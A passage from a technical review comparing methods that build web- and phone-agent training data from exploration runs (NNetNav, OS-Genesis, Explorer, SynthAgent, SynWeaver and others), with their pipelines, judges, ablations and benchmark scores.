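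Pruning ended more than 60% of the WebArena runs after 16 actions. If all of them would otherwise have continued to 40, this saved about 36% of the maximum number of actions. On MiniWoB++, pruning ended 65% of runs after four actions, mostly because those actions had failed to execute. With a limit of 20 steps, that saved at most 52% of the maximum. However, pruning also removes any task that begins with several steps that look pointless on their own, such as hunting through menus for a rarely used setting.

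### From runs to training data

BAGEL sends the agent back to attempt the instruction, but NNetNav trains a model on the exploration run itself, which requires some further processing.

An exploring agent acts before the instruction exists, so its reasons for each action have nothing to do with the instruction. But supervised fine-tuning needs examples in which the reasoning leads from the instruction to the action. NNetNav has a language model rewrite the recorded steps in light of the instruction to provide this reasoning. The rewriting can introduce new errors, because a rewritten action may differ from the one the site responded to. The pipeline also uses best-of-3 sampling, which draws three candidates from a model and keeps the best.

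WebArena and WebVoyager also require an agent to finish with a stop action, which contains the answer if the user asked for information. Exploration runs don't include a stop action, so the model guesses the agent's answer from the instruction and the final page. If the instruction asks for the distance to a coffee shop, for example, the model has to find the figure on the map page. Nobody checks these answers before they are used for training.

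The first public release, in November 2024, included about 6,000 demonstrations. In February 2025, Murty and colleagues added new models, new datasets and tests on live websites. The full collection has about 10,000 demonstrations from 15 live sites and the five self-hosted WebArena sites. On live sites, the agent was not allowed to log in or submit anything, which rules out many tasks that people want done.

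### Results on WebArena and WebVoyager

The team fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on these demonstrations in two passes over the data, using four H100 processors. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, where a model grades the results. The final scores were 1.7 to 2.2 points higher than GPT-4's without special training.

The team also looked at four to six failed runs per site. The fine-tuned agent was good at operating page elements and running searches, but it had trouble avoiding loops and redundant steps, reading figures out of tables, and assembling information that took several queries to find. The training data may be partly responsible for the redundant steps. BAGEL's labeler had to write an instruction to which every step contributed, while NNetNav's only had to check that the run was a valid way of achieving the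 instruction. A run with a detour passes that check, so fine-tuning on it teaches the agent the detour.

Training on demonstrations from the same group of sites improved the score on 13 of 18 sites. The team compared three agents, one trained on WebArena demonstrations, one on live-site demonstrations and one on both. On Google Maps, the agent trained only on WebArena data scored 34.1%, and the one trained on live-site data scored 46.3%. On Wolfram Alpha, the scores were 26.1% and 43.5%. On Hugging Face, the agent trained on live-site data did worse, scoring 18.6% against 30.2%. WebVoyager has only about 43 tasks per site, so one task moves a site's score by more than two points, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any single site's result.

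Murty told Stanford HAI that a model trained on many websites still won't work very well on others, and he called the problem "a game of coverage". On this view, interaction-first data is useful mainly because it is cheap enough to collect again for each new site. With the released code, a developer can supply a starting address and run the pipeline there.

*SynWeaver* (2026), which presents a rival method, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on all the released NNetNav demonstrations and measured 17.26% on WebArena. This is close to NNetNav's original 16.3%, even though the base model is newer, so the demonstrations may be what limits performance. But the two tests used different training setups, so the similar scores may be partly luck.

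Agents with more support have since scored much higher. *WebNavigator* (2026) reached 72.9% on WebArena tasks that span several sites, the hardest kind, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system that looks up a graph of each site's interactions. *MolmoWeb*, an open eight-billion-parameter agent, reached 94.7% on WebVoyager in 2026. It used extra computation at test time and trained on a mixture that included more than 100,000 synthetic demonstrations and 30,000 human ones, so the improvement over 35.2% can't be attributed to any one change.

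### Against instruction-first data

Comparing 16.3% with an untrained model shows that the data helps, but not that acting first was the reason. NNetNav tested this in a smaller experiment that kept the rest of the pipeline as similar as possible. GPT-4o-mini generated all the data. For each WebArena site, NNetNav got 50 exploration runs and the instruction-first method got 50 proposed instructions, based on the landing page and a persona. For MiniWoB++, each method got 80 tries per page on eight of the harder exercises. The same judge filtered both sets of data, and each method contributed the same number of demonstrations. The same small Llama was then fine-tuned on each set.

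A third dataset keeps NNetNav's instructions but not its exploration runs. GPT-4o-mini attempted each instruction from scratch, and those attempts became the training data. This tests how useful the instructions are without the exploration runs.

| Training data | MiniWoB++, mean reward | WebArena, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Instruction-first | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav instructions, new trajectories | 0.36 | 6.0% |
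| NNetNav | 0.48 | 7.2% |

NNetNav beat the instruction-first method by 20 points on MiniWoB++ and by 3.0 points on WebArena. The paper's running text gives this lead as 12 and 1.2 points, but in its table those are the gaps between NNetNav and the dataset with new trajectories.

The dataset with new trajectories falls in between on both benchmarks. On WebArena, NNetNav's instructions account for 1.8 of the 3.0 points when a model carries them out again, and its original trajectories add the other 1.2. On MiniWoB++, the instructions account for 8 of the 20 points and the trajectories for 12. Writing instructions from real interactions therefore seems to help even when the data doesn't keep those interactions. The original trajectories also have an advantage over new ones because each instruction was written to fit its trajectory, whereas a model that starts from the instruction may fail to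 carry it out.

Even if the team ran all 812 WebArena tasks, two equally good agents would fairly often differ by about 1.2 points by chance, so the 1.2-point difference for the original trajectories could be noise. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 3.0-point lead over instruction-first data, and less likely still for the 20-point lead on MiniWoB++, though that test covers only eight toy pages with 20 variations each. The instruction-first method was also basic: it proposed tasks from a landing page and never revised them. The comparison supports acting first over that method at a small scale, but every WebArena score in it is under 8%, and a more careful instruction-first pipeline might have closed the gap.

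### Learning from its own exploration

In the experiments so far, a larger model explored and a smaller one learned, so some of the gain might have come from the larger model's skill, passed on through its runs. The team ruled this out by having Llama 3.1 8B generate its own data. Because they expected the small model to explore badly, they gave it 200 runs per site instead of 50. About 1,000 runs produced 302 demonstrations, and fine-tuning on them raised the model's WebArena success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%.

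No stronger model was involved, so the improvement must come from the websites' responses and from the selection done by the same small model acting as labeler and judge. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a model can learn from interaction itself. However, success rose on only two sites, from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shop and from zero to 7.1% on the map site. It stayed at zero on the forum, the code-hosting site and the shop's admin panel.

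## Explore to find tasks, then carry them out and grade the run: OS-Genesis

NNetNav trains a model on its exploration runs. OS-Genesis, which followed in December 2024, uses exploration only to find tasks and then discards the runs. The reasoning is that clicking around reveals what software can do but is a poor example of how to complete a task, because no user with a goal tries one button after another. So exploration should produce the instruction, and a capable agent should then follow it to produce the trajectory.

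In NNetNav's small comparison, by contrast, the original runs made somewhat better training data than fresh attempts at the same instructions. But those runs already had some direction, because the exploring agent was simulating a particular person. OS-Genesis explores by rule, and its raw runs would teach an agent very little.

### From one click to a task

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, introduced the term reverse task synthesis for the following procedure:

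1. A program works through the interactive elements of an Android emulator or a Chrome browser, clicking, typing and scrolling. Fixed rules choose the actions. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes part only when an input field needs some plausible text.
2. For every action, the program stores a triple consisting of the screen before, the action and the screen after.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as the labeler, sees both screenshots with a red box around the element and writes a low-level instruction, a sentence for that single step. An example is "click the dropdown to display options".
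4. The labeler then considers what a user could do next and writes a high-level instruction, a whole task to which the step might belong. For the dropdown, this might be "configure application settings".
5. GPT-4o attempts each high-level instruction in a new run, and the record of that run becomes the trajectory.
6. A judge, again GPT-4o, scores the run.

For websites, the labeler also receives a short description of the site and some example tasks. Its prompt allows three kinds of task: finding information, reaching a particular page, and changing content or settings. The prompt also instructs the labeler to write creative tasks with details such as file names and times.

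Step 4 gives up the guarantee that the task is possible, which made acting first attractive. Suppose the program clicks on the sorting menu in the mug shop, and the menu opens to show "Price, lowest first". The low-level instruction "Open the sorting menu" accurately describes this step. The labeler might then write "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart", but no run has searched for blue mugs, opened a product page or used the cart. If the shop stocks only white mugs, the task is impossible. Unlike NNetNav's instructions, which describe something the agent has done, those of OS-Genesis are guesses based on one observed step.

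The observed step still gives the labeler more information than a landing page would, because it shows that the menu exists, that it works and which options it contains. Sun and colleagues attribute part of their results to functions found this way, which instruction-first methods (they call them "task-driven") often overlook. However, the labeler has to guess everything after the first step, and the guess isn't tested until GPT-4o attempts the task.

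### Grading runs instead of discarding them

GPT-4o often failed at such tasks, completing 23.70% of those in AndroidWorld and 16.25% of those in WebArena in Sun and colleagues' tests. BAGEL and NNetNav keep only runs that pass their judge, but Sun and colleagues keep every run and train more often on the better ones. They argue that incomplete runs often contain useful steps and make up too much of the data to discard.

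The OS-Genesis judge receives the instruction, the agent's description of each step and the last three screenshots. It gives the run a single score from 1 to 5, based on how fully the agent completed the task and how logically the steps followed one another. A 5 means perfect completion with no noticeable redundancy, a 3 means the agent completed part of the task or ended in a loop, and a 1 means it did nothing meaningful. The prompt also lets the judge raise the score of an unfinished run if the task was complex and the attempt valuable. On 100 runs from each domain, the judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with those of human annotators.

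The score R then sets how often a trajectory appears in training:

$$P(\tau_i)=\frac{R_i}{\sum_{k} R_k}$$

If 400 of 1,000 runs score 1 and the other 600 score 5, the scores add up to 3,400. Sampling in proportion to score then draws about 12% (400/3,400) of the training samples from the low-scoring runs, compared with 40% under uniform sampling and none if those runs were filtered out.

Grading works less well on near-misses. If a run put a white mug in the cart when the task was to buy a blue one, a judge that noticed the color might well still give it a 4, for a task "mostly completed". If all 400 faulty runs were near-misses graded 4, they would supply 35% of the samples. These are also the label errors most likely to teach the agent something false, since a run that ends in a deadlock is unlikely to teach it a wrong way to buy a mug.

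The judge can also miss a mistake made early in a run. In the six-page mug run, the last three screenshots show the product page with white selected, the same page with blue selected, and the cart, but not the sorted list. If the agent had sorted by highest price and described the step as "sort by price, lowest first", the screenshots would show an expensive mug without other mugs' prices for comparison.

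An incomplete run can still be useful because Sun and colleagues train on each step in two ways. Let s be the current screen, c the history, g the high-level instruction, ℓ the low-level instruction for the step and a the action. The two losses for a step are

$$\text{planning: } -\log p(\ell\mid s,g,c)-\log p(a\mid s,g,c,\ell)$$

$$\text{action: } -\log p(a\mid s,c,\ell)$$

The planning loss trains the agent to choose the next step toward the goal, so a run that missed its goal gives it bad examples. The action loss doesn't depend on the goal g. Clicking on "white" is a correct way to carry out "Select white", whatever the user wanted, so a failed run is as good as a successful one for training with the action loss.

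### Results on phones and websites

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on about 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories, which averaged 6.4 steps. The first baseline instead used 1,000 trajectories in which GPT-4o proposed tasks from an app's or site's first screen and carried them out. The second added 500 trajectories for tasks that GPT-4o wrote by imitating earlier ones. The table gives success rates, with the better baseline for each model and benchmark.

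| Model | AndroidWorld: untrained | Best baseline | OS-Genesis | WebArena: untrained | Best baseline | OS-Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 0.00% | 7.14% | 15.18% | 0.00% | 5.81% | 7.88% |
| InternVL2-8B | 2.23% | 5.36% | 16.96% | 0.00% | 7.05% | 9.96% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.89% | 9.82% | 17.41% | 7.47% | 7.05% | 10.79% |

The AndroidWorld result is stronger. OS-Genesis roughly doubled or tripled the best baseline's score on all three models, but the test had only 112 usable tasks, so its 7.6-point lead with Qwen2-VL-7B amounts to eight or nine tasks.

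On WebArena, Sun and colleagues ran one task from each of the benchmark's 241 templates to save money. Qwen2-VL-7B's rise from 7.47% to 10.79% is therefore a gain of eight tasks, from 18 to 26. Two equally good agents would differ by that much roughly one time in five. The leads over the best baselines are also small, at five, seven and nine tasks, but they all favor OS-Genesis, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Training Qwen2-VL-7B on either baseline's data left it slightly worse than before.

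OS-Genesis built its exploration environments on those of the two benchmarks, so the agents were probably tested on familiar apps and sites. AndroidControl is a better test of unfamiliar software, because its recorded human tasks cover 833 apps and OS-Genesis had explored only 20 of them. It checks whether the agent's next action matches the one a person took. Given only the overall goal, Qwen2-VL-7B matched 44.54% of actions after training on OS-Genesis data and 39.36% after training on the best baseline's. When the agent also received a description of the next step, the gap narrowed, with scores of 74.17% and 71.51%. Agents trained on either dataset were therefore about equally good at carrying out a described step, and the OS-Genesis advantage was mostly in deciding what to do next. This suggests that its tasks were better.

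To test the judge, OS-Genesis compared agents trained on all runs equally, on complete runs only, and on runs sampled in proportion to their scores. Graded sampling helped most on AndroidWorld and on the goal-only part of AndroidControl. Keeping only complete runs gave slight gains on such high-level tasks but made the agents worse at carrying out single described steps. This is what one would expect from the two losses, since a strict filter removes good action examples along with bad planning examples. A developer could filter the planning examples strictly but use every run for the action loss, to test whether the graded score adds anything beyond that split.

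A later replication supports the ranking but not the size of the gains. *HATS* (Shao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OS-Genesis on AndroidWorld as a baseline for its own method, using released checkpoints and data where these existed. OS-Genesis again beat both kinds of instruction-first data on all three models, but with Qwen2-VL-7B it led by only 11.50% to 10.43%, or about one task. The test conditions clearly differed, because GPT-4o scored 45.22%, nearly twice its score in the original paper. Researchers also have little reason to get the best out of a baseline that competes with their own method.

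Other work supports separating exploration from execution. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) presents AutoPlay, which explores an environment, writes tasks from what it finds and passes them to a separate executor. Agents trained on its tasks had an average success rate 9.4% higher than agents trained on tasks written without exploration. A rival procedure that also interacted with the environment trailed AutoPlay by 16.6%. These results imply that badly organized exploration can produce less useful tasks than no exploration.

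Sun and colleagues found that OS-Genesis's AndroidWorld scores rose with the number of training trajectories and then leveled off. They attribute the plateau to the small models' limited capacity, the limits of the explored software and GPT-4o's limited ability to turn instructions into complete runs. The last limit has eased since 2024, as newer pipelines can use much stronger models to carry out tasks. OS-Genesis's tasks made better training data than human-written tasks that GPT-4o carried out, but human trajectories were better still.

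### Replaying what the exploration found

Shao and colleagues have two objections to OS-Genesis. They estimate that more than 70% of the traces from random or shallow exploration consist of trivial actions, such as opening a menu or tapping "back". They also object that the labeler writes each instruction once, with no check that following it reproduces the original behavior.

HATS adds this check. It picks out a meaningful stretch of an exploration run, writes an instruction for it, returns to the same starting state and has an agent follow the instruction. It then measures how much of the original behavior came back:

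$$R(A,B)=\frac{\text{actions in } A \text{ that have an equivalent in } B}{\text{actions in } A}$$

A is the exploratory sequence and B the new one. If R is below 0.7, HATS adds missing details to the instruction and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. If the attempt succeeds, it keeps the instruction with the new run; otherwise it discards both. HATS also directs later exploration toward parts of the app where R is low, on the theory that agents most need to practice actions that are hard to describe. In a test on part of AndroidWorld, agents reached 16.00% with instructions written once and 23.07% after three rounds of revision, though a single round didn't help.

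Repeating the same actions is an imperfect test of success. Suppose the exploration had five actions, including the click on blue, and the replay repeated the other four. R would be 0.8, above the threshold, even though the cart would hold a white mug. A language model also decides which actions count as equivalent, so the check depends partly on that model's judgment.

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares outcomes instead. Its agent mostly calls tools, meaning functions that, for example, look up a contact or change a reminder, though some of the environments are shopping sites and toy web pages. After an exploration run achieves something, the pipeline records the evidence and then writes a task. It restores the starting state, and an agent carries out the task with a hidden guide, drawn from the exploration, that helps it reproduce the outcome. The pipeline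 removes the guide before training so that the model learns to carry out tasks without it.

For tasks that change something, the replay must end in the same state as the exploration, ignoring details such as timestamps. For tasks that look something up, the answer must be supported by evidence found during the exploration. Two further model-based checks cover consistency and quality. The process yielded 13,824 demonstrations, and training a 30-billion-parameter model on these alone raised its score from 52.4 to 78.9 on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, and from 16.9 to 28.1 on MCP-Atlas, which covers a wide range of tools. Adding them to demonstrations from artificial environments raised the scores on three benchmarks by 2.2 to 5.0 points, though some of that gain may come from the larger training set.

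Matching end states show that the outcome is reachable and repeatable, but not that the instruction describes it. Suppose the exploration put a white mug in the cart and the labeler wrote "blue". An agent that follows the hidden guide ends with a white mug, so the states match and the pair passes. An agent that follows the instruction ends with a blue mug and fails the comparison, even though its run is correct. Yuan and colleagues guard against this by keeping only tasks that the recorded evidence supports, and their consistency judge may also catch the error, but both depend on a model reading the record correctly.

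Replay also doesn't catch every lucky outcome. If an exploring agent finds the limited-edition mug during a restock, restoring the starting state also restores the stock, so the replay succeeds too.

In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a program for the replay. They record which tool calls follow from one another in real logs, take random walks through these connections while executing each call, and have a model turn each completed chain into a task with scripted checks. They keep the task only if rerunning the chain from the starting state passes checks on the final state, the sequence of calls and the output. No agent has to find the chain from the instruction alone, so the test shows that the chain works but gives little evidence about whether the wording would lead an agent to it.

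A separate rule partly covers the instruction's wording by requiring every value in the chain to come from the instruction, the starting state or an earlier result. If the chain adds the gift message "Happy birthday, Ana" to an order, the instruction has to include that text. But the rule wouldn't require the instruction to mention blue, because the product page already lists that color.

*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several people from the OS-Genesis team, returns to guessing the task but replaces the judge's grade with a check of the result. An agent briefly explores a virtual Ubuntu desktop without changing anything, then proposes an instruction and the conditions that would show success. A separate agent writes code to test those conditions. The code must score the untouched desktop zero, which rules out tasks that are already done. Anthropic's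 Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carries out the task, and the code's score is the main basis for keeping or discarding the run.

In the mug shop, such a checker would look for a blue mug in the cart, so it would accept the correct run and reject the white one regardless of what happened during exploration. An impossible task would produce no successful runs. The conditions can still leave something out, as with the route-planning task whose script accepted driving directions. A model still judges conditions that code can't check, such as how a slide looks. About 31,000 of roughly 83,000 training samples passed the filters. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with the code-based checkers as the reward, the 27-billion-parameter version completed 66.44% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of OSWorld.

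These four designs all need software whose starting state a developer can restore, such as a virtual machine, a database copy or an emulator. A live shop can't be reset, and replaying a purchase there would place a second order. Data from live websites therefore still depends on a model's reading of the pages.

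## Revise the instruction and the trajectory together: Explorer, SynthAgent and SynWeaver

OS-Genesis writes an instruction after one observed click and keeps it fixed while GPT-4o tries to carry it out. If the mug shop stocks only white mugs, the run for "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart" fails and gets a low score. Explorer, SynthAgent and SynWeaver change the instruction instead. All three assume that an agent learns about the site as it works, so an instruction that looked sensible at the first step may turn out to be wrong later.

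Changing the instruction can leave steps in the trajectory that no longer fit it. Suppose the agent searches for "blue mug" and finds none, and the pipeline changes the instruction to "Put the cheapest mug in the cart". The run can now succeed, but its record still begins with a search for a color that the new instruction doesn't mention, and a model trained on it will learn to search for details it wasn't given. So the trajectory needs correcting too. The three systems differ mainly in how often they change the instruction and in what they do with the mismatched steps.

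### Explorer: a new task at every step

Explorer (February 2025) came from Ohio State University and Microsoft. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Explorer*, gave GPT-4o four roles:

1. The proposer sees a site's home page and writes a deliberately vague task, together with the first action toward it.
2. After each action, the refiner reads the current task, the actions so far and the new page. It chooses the next action and rewrites the task to fit everything the agent has done.
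3. When the run ends, the summarizer reads all the actions and screenshots and writes the final instruction. It should state what the user wants and leave out how to get it.
4. The verifier, which is Explorer's judge, reads the instruction, the actions, the screenshots and the text of the last page, and marks the run a success or a failure.

One run began with the task "Find today's deals on Amazon" and ended with the task of checking out with a particular Wi-Fi router at 36% off. The refiner takes such details from pages the agent has already seen, so the refined task is unlikely to call for a product or color that the shop doesn't sell. The summarizer does hindsight relabeling on a run that already had a rough goal.

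Explorer ran on live websites, so its agent was prompted to stop at login pages, robot checks and payment requests. The verifier therefore counts a purchase as complete once the product is in the cart or the checkout page appears. This rule is sensible for collecting data, but it pairs instructions to purchase something, such as a particular IKEA sofa, with runs that end before payment.

Pahuja and colleagues started from 100 high-traffic sites and about 49,000 other popular addresses. They collected 175,000 runs, of which the verifier accepted 94,000, at an average of 7.7 steps and 28 cents each. In many rejected runs the agent wandered, for example by browsing products with no sign that it meant to buy any. Others ended at a robot check or an unresponsive page. For training, the team took 40,000 accepted runs and dropped those with more than two scrolls, to keep the model from learning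 to scroll too much. That left about 30,000.

Explorer tests its fine-tuned models on Mind2Web-Live, which checks whether a run on a live site passes key points marked by annotators. The scores cover the 83 of its 104 tasks whose sites stayed accessible. Fine-tuning raised Microsoft's small Phi-3.5V from 2.4% (two tasks) to 18.1% (15 tasks), and Qwen2-VL-7B from 14.5% (12 tasks) to 19.3% (16 tasks). These are the best of three runs. GPT-4o, which generated the data, scored 25.3%.

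Another test, Multimodal-Mind2Web, compares the agent's next step with the one a person took. Qwen2-VL-7B matched 43.0% of steps after training on Explorer's data, 49.5% after training on the benchmark's own human demonstrations, and 54.3% after training on both. The human demonstrations produced a higher match rate than Explorer's data with far fewer examples, covering only about 1,000 tasks according to *SynWeaver*. They had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test tasks, but adding Explorer's data still raised the match rate by almost five points.

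The team also examined 20 failed runs on Mind2Web-Live. The most common fault was doing things unrelated to the task. Training on runs whose goal kept changing could teach agents to do this, although small models also do it without such training.

### SynthAgent: change the task only when it breaks

Wang, Liang and colleagues developed *SynthAgent* (November 2025) out of doubts about constantly refining the task. They reimplemented Explorer's method on WebArena with a limit of 30 steps. The refiner changed the task 8.6 times per run on average, and 68.3% of the runs reached the limit without finishing. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the data lowered its success rate from 8.80% to 4.44%.

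Wang and colleagues' reimplementation of Explorer, a rival to their own method, is weak evidence about the original. They had to add support for logging in, which the original lacks, and their Explorer runs averaged 20.5 steps, nearly three times the length of the accepted runs in the original dataset. After inspecting the runs, they concluded that the fault lay in Explorer's design, not in their code. The mechanism is still believable, because a refiner that keeps adding detail gives the agent more to do.

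Their own method tries to begin with a better task. On each page, a language model groups the interactive elements by purpose, such as search and filters, cart, reviews or account settings. The explorer then tries up to two unused elements from each group. On a results page with forty mugs, an explorer that clicks at random will mostly click on mugs. Grouping puts the forty product links together, so the explorer also tries the sorting menu and the account page. The average WebArena page had about 46 interactive elements in six groups. GPT-4.1 then proposes a whole task from each recorded step, in the style of OS-Genesis.

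GPT-4.1 also carries out the task, and SynthAgent leaves the instruction alone unless something goes wrong. With g for the current instruction and h for the run so far, it revises the instruction when

$$\neg\,\text{Exists}(g,h)\;\lor\;\text{Missing}(g,h)\;\lor\;\text{Stall}(h)$$

"Exists" is false when the task refers to something the site doesn't have. "Missing" is true when the task lacks a necessary detail, such as a username for a login. "Stall" is true after three actions in a row that change nothing, or when the agent enters the same loop twice. The model fills in the missing detail, replaces the nonexistent item with a real one, or shrinks the goal, but keeps the same type of task. In one run, the task was to find the cheapest vitamin supplement by sorting the search results. The site didn't lead to the expected subcategory, so the model changed the task to finding the lowest-priced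 product in "Health & Household". SynthAgent made an average of two such changes per run.

After the run, GPT-4.1 reads the final instruction and the whole record and cleans up the steps without reopening the browser. It left the record unchanged in 58.6% of its decisions, removed steps in 39.3%, swapped two steps in 1.7% and discarded the run in 0.4%. It can swap only steps that don't affect each other. In one run, the agent had spent 19 steps clicking on an unresponsive sorting control. The cleaned version has nine steps in all.

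### Which corrections helped

Wang and colleagues published SynthAgent at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. Their main test used 226 single-site WebArena tasks, one per template. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 8.80% to 20.80% after training on SynthAgent's data, compared with 13.27% after training on OS-Genesis data that the team regenerated with GPT-4.1. The score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another small open model, rose from 8.85% to 17.26%, compared with 14.60% for OS-Genesis.

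They also trained both models on the benchmark's own tasks. UI-TARS benefited, reaching 23.45%, but Qwen reached only 16.37%, less than with SynthAgent's data. The runs for the benchmark's tasks came from GPT-4.1, which completes 25.22% of the 226 tasks, so most of those runs probably failed. Qwen, at least, did better with invented tasks and cleaner runs than with the real tasks and poor runs.

The ablations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B separate the two corrections. A GPT-4.1 judge decided which training runs had completed their tasks.

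| Corrections used | Training runs judged complete | WebArena success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and trajectory | 96.5% | 20.80% |
| Task only | 73.8% | 16.81% |
| Trajectory only | 47.4% | 15.93% |
| Neither | no figure | 15.93% |

Correcting the tasks and cleaning up the trajectories together gained eleven tasks out of 226, while correcting the tasks alone gained two and cleaning up the trajectories alone gained none. This fits the argument that the corrections depend on each other. If the task is impossible, deleting steps can't make the run succeed, and if the task changed halfway, the early steps serve a goal that is no longer in the instruction. Exploring without the element groups lost eight tasks.

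These differences are all small enough to need caution, because two equally good agents with independent results would differ by eleven or more tasks nearly one time in five. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, training on SynthAgent's data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across three judges from 14.29% to 23.56%. The judges' scores for the trained agent ranged from 15.67% to 31.67%, but the score rose under all three.

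### SynWeaver: map the site, then edit both at once

*SynWeaver* (August 2026) addresses a weakness in SynthAgent, which corrects the task and the steps separately. Changing only the task during the run tends to bend it toward the steps already taken, so the instruction starts to read like a procedure. Keeping the task fixed afterward may mean throwing away a run that would have suited a slightly different task. SynWeaver therefore lets one model edit the task and the steps together during the run. It also learns the site first to try to reduce the number of edits needed.

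A crawler explores the site depth-first from the home page, following each path as deep as it goes before trying the next. It builds a map in which each distinct page state is a node and each interaction that leads from one state to another is an edge. To tell whether two pages are the same, it compares their addresses, then their text structure, and uses a vision model only if those checks are inconclusive. For a long list, such as forty mugs, a language model judges whether the items all do the same thing, and if so the crawler tries just one.

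After exploring a branch, the crawler has to return to where the branch started. It closes the new tab or presses the back button, and if neither works, it replays the shortest known route from the home page. Exploring depth-first keeps these returns rare. The crawler is not allowed to click some buttons, such as those for logging out or deleting the account.

On the five WebArena sites, the team kept 559 states and 794 transitions after thinning out the much larger maps of GitLab and the shop's admin panel. The online-maps site produced only 16 of each. A language model turned these states and transitions into 3,500 training examples of five kinds: describing a page, answering a question about it, explaining what an element does, predicting what an action will change, and working out which action caused a change. The team then used these examples to train the small model that would later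 become the agent. On 200 questions about interactions outside the maps, its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 89.0%, slightly above the 87.5% scored by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This site-trained model proposes a task from each transition in the map. Gemini 3 Flash then carries out the task. When it gives up, because the task lacks a detail, conflicts with the site or has stalled, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the record and chooses between two kinds of edit:

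- In a task-only edit, it rewrites the instruction and keeps every step. The agent must be able to finish the new task in two or three more steps.
- In a joint edit, it also deletes or reorders steps and rewrites the reasoning attached to them, so that the shortened run reads as a coherent attempt at the new task.

In the run with the nonexistent blue mug, editing only the task might produce "Put the cheapest mug in the cart". If the agent had opened and closed several menus before giving up, editing the trajectory as well would remove those steps.

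The finished run then goes through three programmed checks. It must end with an explicit completion action, it must stay within the step limit without an execution error, and it must not go round in circles. To detect circles, the program looks for a block of ℓ steps that repeats r more times in a row within a run of n steps. The run fails if

$$\frac{\ell\, r}{n} > 0.4 \quad\text{or}\quad r \ge 4$$

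A 12-step run that opens and closes the same menu four times in a row has ℓ = 2 and r = 3, which gives 0.5, so it fails. A failed run goes back to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can rewrite the task, delete or reorder steps, revise the reasoning and add a missing completion action. The repaired pair goes through the same checks, and this repeats until it passes or the model judges it beyond repair. This process kept 822 of the 826 candidates.

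None of the three checks compares the run with the instruction. The white-mug run ends properly, is short and has no loops, so it would pass as a demonstration of buying a blue mug. BAGEL, NNetNav and Explorer all use a judge at this point, but SynWeaver relies on Gemini to detect the mismatch during the run.

### The four methods on equal terms

SynWeaver also reports the most useful side-by-side test of this family of methods. It trains the same models separately on 1,000 public trajectories each from NNetNav, OS-Genesis and SynthAgent, and on its own 822. It then tests them on the same 226-task WebArena selection and on 388 WebVoyager tasks across nine live sites.

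| Demonstrations | WebArena, Qwen3-VL-8B | WebArena, InternVL3-8B | WebVoyager, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 11.95% | 8.85% | 13.40% |
| NNetNav | 14.16% | 10.62% | 17.53% |
| OS-Genesis | 15.93% | 11.06% | 19.33% |
| SynthAgent | 16.81% | 12.83% | 22.42% |
| SynWeaver | 19.91% | 14.16% | 27.06% |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, which is better evidence than any single gap. SynWeaver completes seven more WebArena tasks than SynthAgent with Qwen3-VL-8B (45 against 38) and three more with InternVL3-8B. Two equally good agents would differ by at least seven tasks about two times in five. SynWeaver's 18-task lead on WebVoyager is harder to attribute to chance, but a model grades that benchmark.

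The other rows should also be compared with a model trained only on SynWeaver's 3,500 site examples, not with the untrained model, because every method started from a model already trained on those examples. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the examples alone gave 14.16% on WebArena. Adding NNetNav's demonstrations left the score unchanged, while adding those from OS-Genesis raised it by four tasks, those from SynthAgent by six and those from SynWeaver by 13.

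Sharing the starting point gave the rival methods site knowledge that their own pipelines don't supply. It may still have suited SynWeaver best, because its demonstrations came from the same transitions that the site examples describe. That can't fully explain SynWeaver's lead, since its demonstrations without any site examples reached 18.58%, higher than every rival method with site examples.

The teacher models also differ in quality. SynWeaver generated its data with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas OS-Genesis used GPT-4o and SynthAgent used GPT-4.1. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes in any pipeline, so some of SynWeaver's lead probably comes from its newer teachers.

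With all of its released data, SynthAgent rose to 18.58%, three tasks behind SynWeaver's score with 822 pairs. SynWeaver reached 23.89% with 2,581 trajectories, close to the roughly 2,500 that SynthAgent's pipeline produced. At that size the gap is 12 tasks, which is stronger evidence for SynWeaver than the headline comparison.

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B. Their scores for the five sites add up to 36 of 226 tasks (15.9%) for the untrained model and 55 (24.3%) after training on SynthAgent's data. *SynWeaver* reports 27 for the untrained model. The two teams' results for the same untrained model on the same kind of task selection therefore differ by nine tasks, which is more than the gap between SynthAgent and SynWeaver in the matched test. The ranking holds within one team's setup, and a third team would have to repeat it before anyone relied on it.

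SynWeaver's ablations, also on WebArena with Qwen3-VL-8B, resemble SynthAgent's. The agent solved 11 fewer tasks when tasks and trajectories were corrected separately instead of together, 10 fewer when random exploration replaced the map, 12 fewer without the final checks and repairs, and 5 fewer when Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the tasks instead of the small site-trained model. Several of these reduced versions barely beat the model that had no demonstrations, which suggests either that the parts depend on each other or that the test is too small to distinguish them.

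### Runs that nobody performed

Joint editing can produce records of events that didn't happen. Explorer mostly avoids this because its summarizer rewrites only the instruction. SynthAgent and SynWeaver also change the actions, and neither runs the edited trajectory in a browser.

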